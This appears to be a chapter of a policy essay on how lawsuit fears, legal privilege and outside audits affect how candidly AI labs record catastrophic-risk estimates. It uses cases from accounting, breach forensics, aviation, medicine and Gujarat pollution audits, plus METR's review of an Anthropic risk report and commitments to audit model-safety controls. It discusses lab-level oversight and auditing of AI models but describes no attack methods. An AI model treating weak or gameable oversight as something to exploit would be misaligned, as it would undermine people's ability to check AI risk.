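Suppose the hospitals in the ransomware example sue the lab. The lab's lawyers privately think it has a 75% chance of losing and would then owe between $50 million and $300 million in damages. The rule gives no percentages, but many accountants would call a 75% chance "probable." If no figure in the range is more likely than the others, the lab must deduct the lowest, $50 million. If this is the lab's only big lawsuit, the hospitals' lawyers will see the deduction and refuse to settle for less.

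The lab's auditors want to ask its lawyers about the case, but a lawyer who answers candidly may lose privilege. In December 1975 the American Bar Association adopted a policy to deal with this problem, and the accountants' professional body wrote a matching standard for auditors, an arrangement lawyers still call "the treaty".

Under the treaty, lawyers tell auditors about their clients' lawsuits but normally predict the result only in clear cases. They call a loss "probable" only if the client's chance of winning is slight, and "remote" only if the other side's chance is slight. They estimate the size of a loss only if there is little chance that the estimate is wrong.

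The same word therefore has two thresholds. At 75%, the accounting rule probably calls for a number, but the lawyers can decline to give an opinion. The auditors then have little evidence to challenge a company that says it can't estimate the loss.

FASB proposed in 2008 to require companies to disclose much more about possible losses, including numerical estimates. Companies and their lawyers objected that opponents would use the figures against them. A revised proposal in 2010 met similar objections, and FASB dropped the project in July 2012.

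By then the SEC's staff had been pressing companies to comply with the old rule, and disclosure had improved. In early 2011, several large banks began publishing a range of possible losses for all their lawsuits combined. A combined figure gives investors some idea of the total without revealing to any one opponent what the bank expects to pay in that opponent's case.

The ranges could still be very loose. At the end of 2012, JPMorgan Chase estimated its reasonably possible losses, beyond what it had already set aside, at zero to about $6 billion. It then recorded about $11 billion of legal expense in 2013. Some of that expense may have come from claims the bank couldn't have estimated a year earlier, so this is an imperfect test of its estimate. But a range that starts at zero commits a company to very little, and the top of this one also seems to have been too low.

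### What breach investigators leave unwritten

After hackers break into a company, it needs to learn how they got in, but it may have to hand over what it learns to the people who sue it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how companies handle this conflict. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

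The company often calls a lawyer first, who then hires a cybersecurity firm to investigate. The lawyer hopes to keep the findings confidential through privilege or the *work-product* rule, which protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups".

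Several lawyers were less likely to want a report if the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, and more likely to want one if the company had been well protected. Anyone studying security failures through the reports that exist would therefore see too few of the worst ones.

Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a particular server vulnerable.

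Recommendations are a particular worry. If a report suggests nine improvements and the company makes three, the victims of the next attack can ask why it didn't make the other six. Some lawyers therefore want investigators to give advice only in conversation. One investigator objected that nobody can read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. Others said that technical staff need a written recommendation to get money from their managers, and that spoken advice is lost when the people who heard it leave.

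The lawyers had reasonable arguments too. Early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive concluded that the attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed the breach had started earlier. A theory like that could look like an admission if a plaintiff found it in an email. Some lawyers also thought cybersecurity firms filled their reports with generic recommendations to sell more services.

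Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common these practices are or prove what causes them, but a comparison with Britain supports their explanation. Woods told The Stack, a technology news site, that the extreme version of this approach is much less common in Britain, where lawsuits over breaches matter less.

A lab's risk estimate is more like a security audit done before a breach than an investigation done afterwards. Courts rarely let companies withhold such audits in lawsuits. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold two years of technology audits after a 2015 breach, the court did not allow it because the audits were a normal part of the company's business.

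Most interviewees nevertheless thought that companies kept testing their security, because preventing a breach mattered more than avoiding an embarrassing document. This is some evidence against the theory that a duty to disclose bad results leads companies to stop looking for them.

Concern about liability weakened the wording of risk assessments more than the testing. Some lawyers toned down assessments before the client saw them. One received a report full of red warnings and told the investigators to keep it as a draft. Under similar pressure, an AI lab might still test its safeguards but omit from its report that a third of attackers got past them.

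### The Capital One ruling

Many of the lawyers blamed a 2020 court decision for making them more cautious. The case arose from a 2019 breach in which a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the three signed a new agreement for Mandiant to investigate under Debevoise's direction.

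Mandiant delivered its report to Debevoise in September. According to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *No Protection for Vendor's Forensic Report in Post-Breach Litigation?*, the report then went to the bank's legal department, its board, about 50 employees, various regulators and its outside accountants.

When customers sued and demanded the report, Capital One argued that it was work product. The magistrate judge asked whether Mandiant would have written much the same report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. She or he would have to answer no for the bank to win, and the answer was yes. Willkie (2020), a law firm, lists four facts that counted against the bank:

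- It had worked with Mandiant for a long time.
- Mandiant provided the same services under the old contract and the new agreement.
- The bank had classed Mandiant's fee as a "business-critical" expense instead of a legal one.
- So many people received the report that it clearly mattered for business and regulatory reasons.

A district judge upheld the decision on June 25, 2020, as National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* reports.

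The reasoning is sound, since the work-product rule exists to protect preparation for lawsuits, and a bank has to investigate a breach whether or not anyone sues. But the decision gives companies a reason to make their reports less useful, because the more employees learn from a report, the harder it is to argue that the company commissioned it for its lawyers.

Lawyers responded by showing findings to fewer people and favouring investigators who had never worked for the client. These investigators therefore had to learn the client's systems during the emergency. One lawyer said about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling, and at least 75% did not afterwards.

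Companies can reduce the conflict by paying for two investigations, one for their lawyers and one for the team repairing their systems. The Circuit Rider, a legal journal, describes three cases in which courts upheld privilege, including one about a breach at the retailer Target. In each, the consultants who helped the lawyers didn't share their work with the repair team. But two investigations can be expensive, and most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed said the practice wasn't common. An AI lab that copied this approach would have one risk estimate for its engineers and another for its lawyers, and would eventually have to explain any difference between them.

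Insurers, however, could push companies to put more in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim over an AI system. Cyber insurers have often done the opposite by sending customers straight to law firms, which then refuse to give the insurers anything in writing.

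### General Motors' list of words to avoid

In 2014 the US car safety regulator fined General Motors $35 million for being too slow to report a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The settlement made public a 2008 presentation in which GM gave its engineers a list of 69 terms to avoid in their reports. The list included "deathtrap", "widow-maker" and "Hindenburg", but also "defect", "safety" and "serious". GM suggested writing "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

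Some of this was good advice. Calling a car a "deathtrap" gives a plaintiff's lawyer a memorable word to quote in court and doesn't tell other engineers what is wrong. But the words "defect" and "safety" help readers decide how urgently to act. GM's engineers had classified the ignition switch as a customer convenience problem, so they treated it as less urgent than a safety problem.

They had made that mistake by 2005, so the presentation can't have caused it and at most made it harder to correct. The lawyer Anton Valukas, who investigated for GM's board in 2014, also found employees who took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

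"Does not perform to design" is also a hedge, because the tester in the hospital example could write it whether 1% or 90% of attackers got past the safeguards.

### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

In early 2009, months of small tremors worried people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. The government's Major Risks Commission met there on March 31. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists don't regard such tremors as a sign of safety. At the meeting, scientists said a large earthquake was unlikely but they couldn't rule it out.

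Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. They argued that the group had assessed the risk superficially and reassured people who would otherwise have left their homes. They didn't argue that anyone should have predicted the earthquake.

In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. The commission's president resigned the next day. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and cut the sentence of De Bernardinis, the official who had offered reassurance without scientific support, to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015.

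While the original convictions were under appeal, Italian experts had a strong reason to give warnings. In January 2013, after tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, officials warned that more could follow. Thousands of people spent a winter night outside their homes, but no major earthquake came.

This is suggestive because officials had reassured residents in a similar situation four years earlier. But one false alarm can't show that the warning was a mistake. Small tremors raise the chance of a large earthquake, but that chance usually remains low, so most justified warnings will look like false alarms, as most junk ratings do. To tell whether the trial made warnings excessive, researchers would need to compare many warnings from before and after it, along with the probabilities behind them.

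### When fear of a lawsuit brings bad news out sooner

More warnings can also be an improvement. If a company hides bad news, more investors buy its shares at too high a price and can sue when the news comes out. A company that expects this has a reason to disclose bad news early.

*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) examined what Nasdaq companies said about their earnings in the 1980s. Companies warned investors in advance of about 25% of earnings reports that fell far below expectations. They made early announcements before less than 10% of other earnings reports. Fear of lawsuits probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because managers may also have wanted to protect their reputations with investors.

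Companies also tended to give good news as a figure or a range for the year's earnings, and bad news as a general statement about the current quarter. An AI lab under similar pressure might tell investors sooner that its safeguards were failing, but not how often they failed.

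## Can the law protect a candid estimate?

If fear of a lawsuit makes people write less, the law could prevent a candid estimate from being used against the people who wrote it. US law already gives this kind of protection to pilots, hospitals and, in many states, companies that check themselves for pollution. The protections differ in strength. A privilege lets a company withhold a document from its opponent. A bar on use lets anyone read the document but keeps it out of the trial. Immunity removes the liability or the penalty. AI labs get very little of any of these protections for their risk estimates.

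### Why ordinary safety work isn't privileged

Attorney-client privilege covers communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court let a drug company withhold what its managers had told its lawyers about payments to foreign officials. But the Court said the underlying facts were not privileged, so the government could ask the managers the same questions itself.

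In the hospital example, the lab could withhold a memo asking its lawyer whether assuming 10% would look negligent. It couldn't withhold the results of the test in which about a third of attackers got past the safeguards, even if it had sent the lawyer a copy. It probably couldn't withhold its estimate of the annual risk either. Courts generally ask whether legal advice was the main purpose of a document, or at least a significant one, and a lab needs that estimate to decide whether to release the model. Capital One couldn't withhold its breach report under a similar standard.

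Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops victims from using a repair made after an accident to prove earlier negligence. The lab could therefore strengthen its safeguards the day after the attack without giving the hospitals evidence that it had been negligent. But most courts don't extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair.

Some companies have asked for a broader privilege covering *self-critical analysis*, an organisation's frank review of its own conduct. The idea comes largely from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a dead patient's estate sought the minutes of staff meetings that had reviewed the death. The judge refused, reasoning that doctors would be unlikely to criticise a colleague's work if their remarks could be used in a malpractice suit.

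In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for the western states held that even if the privilege existed, it wouldn't cover routine safety reviews done before an accident. The court reasoned that companies would carry out those reviews anyway because they want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

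That explains why companies hold reviews, but not why anyone would be candid in them. Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews with breach lawyers fit both points. Companies kept testing their security, but lawyers toned down the written results. Two years before *Dowling*, in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, the Supreme Court refused to let a university withhold confidential reviews of a professor's work. It accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought that others would back up their judgements with specific examples. A tester who expects a court to read her message might likewise add her method and the number of attempts, which would also help her colleagues.

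The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, said in 2000 that it had never recognised the privilege. California's state courts can't create it because the state's Evidence Code leaves new privileges to the legislature, so a lab there would need a statute to claim it.

### Aviation: read the report, but don't show it to the jury

A US federal statute bars any use of the National Transportation Safety Board's plane crash reports in suits for damages. The board's regulations apply the bar only to reports containing its conclusions, such as the probable cause, so its investigators' factual reports remain available as evidence. A victim's lawyer can show the jury what the instruments recorded, but needs her own expert to explain why the plane crashed.

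The board publishes its conclusions, so lawyers can read them and then look for the evidence, even though they can't use the conclusions themselves in court. A similar rule for AI would let everyone read a lab's estimate of 4% and would only stop the hospitals from showing it to a jury. But the comparison is imperfect, because the board is a government agency with no stake in the lawsuit, and the rule wasn't written to make airlines candid about themselves.

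Pilots get a different kind of protection through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It collects accounts of errors and near misses and removes the names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally waive the penalty, though it can still find that the pilot broke the rule. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and it protects individuals only from their regulator. An AI version might therefore help an engineer who had switched off a filter by mistake, but it wouldn't protect the lab once the hospitals had sued.

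NASA has received more than two million reports, but nobody knows how many it would have received without the waiver. In Denmark, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year after a 2001 reform made reporting confidential and free of punishment. The same reform made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't all be attributed to immunity, and the figures don't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

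US airlines also collect safety reports from their crews and share them with the FAA. Federal law keeps information that airlines volunteer out of public records requests, but courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can demand it from the airline. In 1997 a federal court in Florida granted a qualified privilege in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to grant one in litigation over a crash in Lexington.

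### Medicine: an argument about where the line falls

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 comes closest to what an AI lab might want. Hospitals can send analyses of their errors to a *patient safety organisation*, which looks for patterns across many hospitals. The material they prepare for this purpose is privileged, with narrow exceptions. Patients keep access to their medical records and to anything the hospital collected separately. For example, if a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, the note recording it stays available, but a hospital committee's discussion of how it happened doesn't.

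Hospitals and patients have fought ever since over whether the Act protects records that fall in between. Many states require hospitals to record serious incidents, and some hospitals put those records into the protected system. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court held that the Act didn't protect an incident report that state law required. Florida's highest court reached a similar result in 2017, partly because voters had added a right to see such records to the state constitution. A federal appeals court has since read the Act more broadly, holding in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024) that material can stay privileged even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose.

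The Kentucky and Florida approach would give an AI lab little protection. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk, so a court could say that the lab was already required to produce most of the estimates worth protecting.

The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. These hospitals were giving opinions of a service they chose to join, so their answers don't show that patients did better, or that the privilege mattered more than the analysis.

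### Environmental audits: did protection make companies look?

Researchers have tested this question most directly in studies of pollution. In 1993 Oregon became the first state to let companies withhold their own environmental audits. More than 20 states followed with laws that gave companies this privilege, immunity from penalties for violations they find, report and fix, or both. The laws generally don't protect data that other rules require a company to collect. A company usually loses the protection if it commits fraud or doesn't fix the problem promptly.

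A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear difference in auditing between states with these laws and states without them, which is what the reasoning in *Dowling* would lead us to expect. Immunity seems to have done more for disclosure. Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they had immunity, and also if they had recently faced enforcement action, which suggests that leniency works best on companies that expect to be caught.

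Companies also seem to disclose mostly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared violations disclosed under the EPA's own leniency policy with violations the agency had found itself, and found that the disclosed ones were typically minor and more often about paperwork than emissions. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied Michigan, which has both a privilege and immunity, and found that audits had no significant long-run effect on whether factories complied with hazardous waste rules. None of these studies measured how frankly people wrote, so a privilege could have improved the audits without increasing their number. Still, the studies are a reason to doubt that legal protection would lead a lab to disclose its worst news.

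### SB 53's confidential summaries

SB 53 already gives labs some secrecy. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internally used models public. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that requirement among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The state disaster agency receives confidential summaries instead and must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

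This fits the law's purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as giving the government better evidence about AI risks before it writes further rules. A lab can give the state an estimate of 4% without the figure immediately becoming public.

The exemption from public records law gives much less protection in court, because it only controls what the state hands out. The hospitals could still demand the lab's own copy in discovery, as the Lexington plaintiffs could demand reports from the airline. The lab's lawyers will therefore edit the summary as if a plaintiff were going to read it, and the public won't see it in the meantime.

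The experts at the 2026 risk-modelling workshop wanted more legal protection. Jackson and colleagues report their worry that, without it, someone who knows of a dangerous scenario that has no fix yet has a strong reason to keep quiet. The workshop report recommends a safe harbour for good-faith reporting, with trusted technical bodies receiving more detail than the public. It also cites NASA's system as a model of a neutral third party that companies will talk to. It doesn't settle whether the safe harbour would block only action by regulators or lawsuits by victims as well, and most of the disagreement is about victims.

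### Immunity in exchange for openness

Several bills would go beyond protecting documents and limit the lab's liability. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two that were pending in August 2025. Under California's SB 813, private bodies chartered by the attorney general would audit labs, and a certified lab would gain a defence against suits over injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from suits over errors their AI makes when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use it. In return, developers would publish detailed documentation, including known ways the product fails, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or fraudulently.

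Haykel's objections to SB 813 resemble common criticisms of credit ratings. The private bodies need labs as customers, so they may compete by being lenient. An audit can also go out of date within weeks, and the attorney general may lack the expertise to notice. Trout and colleagues also warn against blanket immunity for certified companies. They would prefer that governments change discovery rules so that companies stop hiding what they learn from incidents.

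Illinois' SB 3444 was broader. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer wouldn't have been liable for "critical harms" it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have had to publish safety reports. According to PPC Land, which reported OpenAI's support for the bill, critical harms begin at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The $500 million hospital attack could fall below both thresholds, so a careless lab would pay for that attack but not for one twice the size.

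Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass and that Anthropic was backing a different one. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law through another bill, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups that law with California's and New York's laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace these state laws with federal duties. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill preserves generally applicable laws, which should leave ordinary negligence suits alone. The bill's text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies California's confidential summaries but narrows its ban on misleading statements. A lab would break the federal rule only if it *knowingly* said something inaccurate or gave a false impression in its public report on a model.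 An executive who sincerely claimed that 10% of attackers get through, without having read the test results, could violate SB 53 but probably not this rule. The federal rule would therefore protect honest mistakes, but it would also give executives a reason not to read the results.

The bill would give its strongest protection to outsiders. PolicyRisk summarises it as granting licensed verifiers broad immunity, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23. It hadn't reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had done so by then.

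Other drafts would make labs easier to sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate proposal for a duty of care. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House draft meant to help injured people claim damages. A lab can't plan its record-keeping around any of these drafts yet.

### What the injured would lose

If a privilege had covered everything the lab wrote about risk, the hospitals would still know that criminals had used the model, but they couldn't show that a tester had measured the weakness, that she had told her colleagues, or that nobody had replied. They would have to persuade a jury that the lab should have known about a danger, without access to the proof that it did know, and they would have almost no chance of winning punitive damages.

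The privilege would do harm even before a trial, because it would mostly benefit careless labs. A careful lab's files would already help it in court, but a careless lab could skip repairs, keep the evidence secret and pay less after a disaster. Other labs would see that this was cheaper, and customers and insurers couldn't tell careful labs from careless ones. *Dowling* further weakens the case for the privilege, since on its reasoning companies review their safety partly because they fear lawsuits. Without that fear, they may stop doing candid reviews. The environmental studies found no clear increase in auditing to offset that loss.

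Limits on damages weaken deterrence in the same way. If halving the number of attackers who get past the safeguards would halve the risk of the hospital attack, it would reduce expected harm by $5 million a year. A lab liable for all the damage would spend $3 million to do this. If the lab's liability were capped at $100 million, its own expected saving would fall to $1 million, and it would not spend the $3 million.

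Haykel proposes a cap as one way to avoid full immunity. He also suggests granting immunity only against parties that have a contract with the lab, which is better for the hospitals than a cap. Businesses that chose to use the model would have accepted the risk, but bystanders could still sue for everything they lost.

### Can the law shield opinions and leave facts open?

Supporters of protection can reply that a shield needn't cover everything. Lawyer-client privilege, the aviation rule and the patient safety law all leave underlying facts available in some form. A statute for AI could do the same:

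| Record in the hospital example | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Logs in which 33 of 100 test attacks succeed | Open |
| The tester's message that about a third got through | Open |
| The safety team's estimate of a 4% annual risk | Shielded |
| A colleague's guess that the true figure is 10% | Shielded |
| The decision to release the model, and who made it | Open |

This would leave the hospitals with a good case for compensation. Negligence depends on what a reasonable lab would have concluded, and an expert can work that out by putting the 33% from the logs into the lab's own calculation. The split also puts the protection where it is needed, since a lab that fears lawsuits is more likely to suppress an overall estimate than to suppress test results its engineers need for repairs.

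The line between fact and judgement would be hard to hold, as it has been in medicine. Even a finding that a third of attacks got through depends on someone's choice of attacks and definition of success, so a lab could describe its test results as expert judgement and claim protection for them. The statute would have to exclude all measurements from protection, including any in a memo full of opinions. It would also have to stop the lab from showing the jury a reassuring estimate while withholding the alarming ones.

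Punitive damages are a harder problem because they depend on what senior people believed. If the chief executive wrote "I think this will probably kill someone" and released the model anyway, her opinion is the most important fact in the case. A judge could read the shielded material privately and release it if it suggested conscious disregard of the danger. But staff would then have to trust the judge to tell a frank worry from a confession, and the riskiest estimates to write down would be the most alarming ones, which the lab most needs to hear.

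Misleading statements need an exception too. If the lab published "very low" while its safety team believed 20%, the private estimate might be the only proof that the lab had deceived the public. But investors' claims can run to billions of dollars, so if the shield didn't cover them, a listed company's lawyers would be nearly as nervous as before. The law could grant the shield only if the lab gave the same estimate, unedited, to a regulator with the power to act on it. The regulator could then compare 20% with "very low" without waiting for a lawsuit. It would also need enough expertise to challenge a low estimate, such as 2%, because a lab could file one just to get the shield.

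## Can someone outside the company make the estimate?

A regulator that lacks the expertise to challenge a lab's estimate could require the lab to hire an outsider to check it. Outside auditors already check company accounts, food safety and carbon offsets. Usually the company being audited picks and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient that credit rating agencies had. The best evidence on whether a different arrangement works comes from an experiment with factories in India.

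### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the regulator. The written safeguards were strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

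*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audits were close to worthless in practice. The plants that reported what they paid for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average. For most plants, that was less than it cost to take the readings and have a laboratory analyse them. Some auditors presumably made up the numbers.

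To measure the plants' actual pollution, the researchers sent independent technical agencies to test for the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Under the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously low result. The estimator who believed 5% and reported exactly 3%, the lab's release limit, also changed the number just enough to pass.

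The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
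- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate readings, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

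Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new system, where the factory no longer chose or paid them and someone might check their work. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors.

Every plant in the treatment group got all four changes, so the study measured their combined effect but not how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own, but it comes from comparing the two years rather than from random assignment. A government that copied only the central payment, for example, would have no assurance that it would work.

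AI differs in a more basic way, because no instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe. Back-checks would work well, but only for the parts of an estimate that someone can measure again, such as how many attackers get past the safeguards. If an auditor falsified five results and a second team repeated a random fifth of all the tests, the second team would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones. With ten false results, the chance would be 89%.

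Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors, but few organisations can test the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists rapid growth in the number of auditors, and credible oversight of them, among the conditions for such audits to work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's survey

The evaluation group METR has done some of the most detailed outside reviews of a lab's risk estimates. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, where the company called the risk from automated research "very low".

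Most of Anthropic's tests in this area had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. As METR points out, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could hardly support the words "very low".

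The survey's framing may also have pushed answers down. The survey told employees that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached Anthropic's next safety level, and it placed the question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them at work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

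Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR called this a significant problem in its original review, then removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

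METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and nothing in them suggested that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The procedure is still biased, because questioning only the alarming answers will lower the total for the same reason that repeating only the alarming safeguard tests will.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that its model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without fully automating it. For example, it might run and analyse every experiment while humans still chose the direction.

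METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen nothing else. It still agreed with the rating because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

So Anthropic's estimate was probably accurate, but the company hadn't shown enough to defend it. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR makes the release look better in hindsight, but Anthropic couldn't have relied on it because it didn't exist when the model was released. METR's review also came too late to inform the decision, since it officially started in March and finished in late April.

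During this pilot, Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR was free to tell people it was doing the review, so outsiders would have noticed if the result had never appeared. For future reviews, METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to removing sensitive details.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect in July 2026, gives reviewers more freedom than METR had in the pilot. Reviewers can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also say whether they agree with the reasons for the redactions in the public version, and whether the redacted material matters to any of their disagreements with the company.

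The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic picks the reviewer, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice. The policy also says that reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation, so a reviewer could still depend on them for most of both.

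Reviewers see nearly everything in the report. Anthropic can withhold a passage from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak. This exception could matter in a lawsuit, because a company that shows its lawyer's memo to an outsider may lose attorney-client privilege over it. A reviewer might never learn what the lawyers thought of an estimate, though she should still see the test results behind it.

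The main weakness is that the review is seldom compulsory. Anthropic must commission one if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the report's public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions are met. The Trust can also demand a review at any time, but it may keep the result private.

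Anthropic judged in August that none of its models had crossed the threshold, so its policy didn't require an outside review of that month's report. In October the company mentioned "several reviews of our Risk Reports" by METR over the past year, but that doesn't establish whether anyone outside reviewed the whole August report. The threshold also makes outside review depend on Anthropic's judgement of whether a model has crossed it, which is the judgement that most needs review. The February review was voluntary, and it found that Anthropic had argued badly for its view that no model was near the threshold.

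Reviewers have since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. People who work inside a company can find problems that nobody thought to put in a report. With that access, reviewers could have asked who was using Claude without its bioweapon filters, for example, instead of checking Anthropic's incomplete list.

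But working closely with a company can weaken independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. He doubts that METR would meet the standard for a financial auditor.

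METR's criticism of the staff survey is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But METR accepted the "very low" rating in the same review, so the case doesn't show what would happen if it thought a major release was too dangerous. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could close a factory, while METR can only publish its findings.

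### What will the new auditors check?

An "audit" of a risk estimate can mean three different jobs. In the hospital example, the results might look like this:

| Job | Question | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Check the procedure | Did the lab do what it promised? | The lab ran every test in its framework and kept the results |
| Check the reasoning | Does the evidence support the estimate? | One team's ten attempts can't establish that only 10% of attackers get through |
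| Make a fresh estimate | How likely is the harm? | The auditor's own attackers got through 25% of the time, so the annual risk is about 5%, not 2% |

A lab could pass a check of its procedure even if its estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. Checking the reasoning can expose the error but may not produce a better number, as happened when the Lewis group reviewed the Reactor Safety Study.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the largest new commitment to outside auditing, seems closest to a check of procedure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary agreement with President Trump in September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the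 controls work, and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports.

In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor could start work before there is a standard to audit against.

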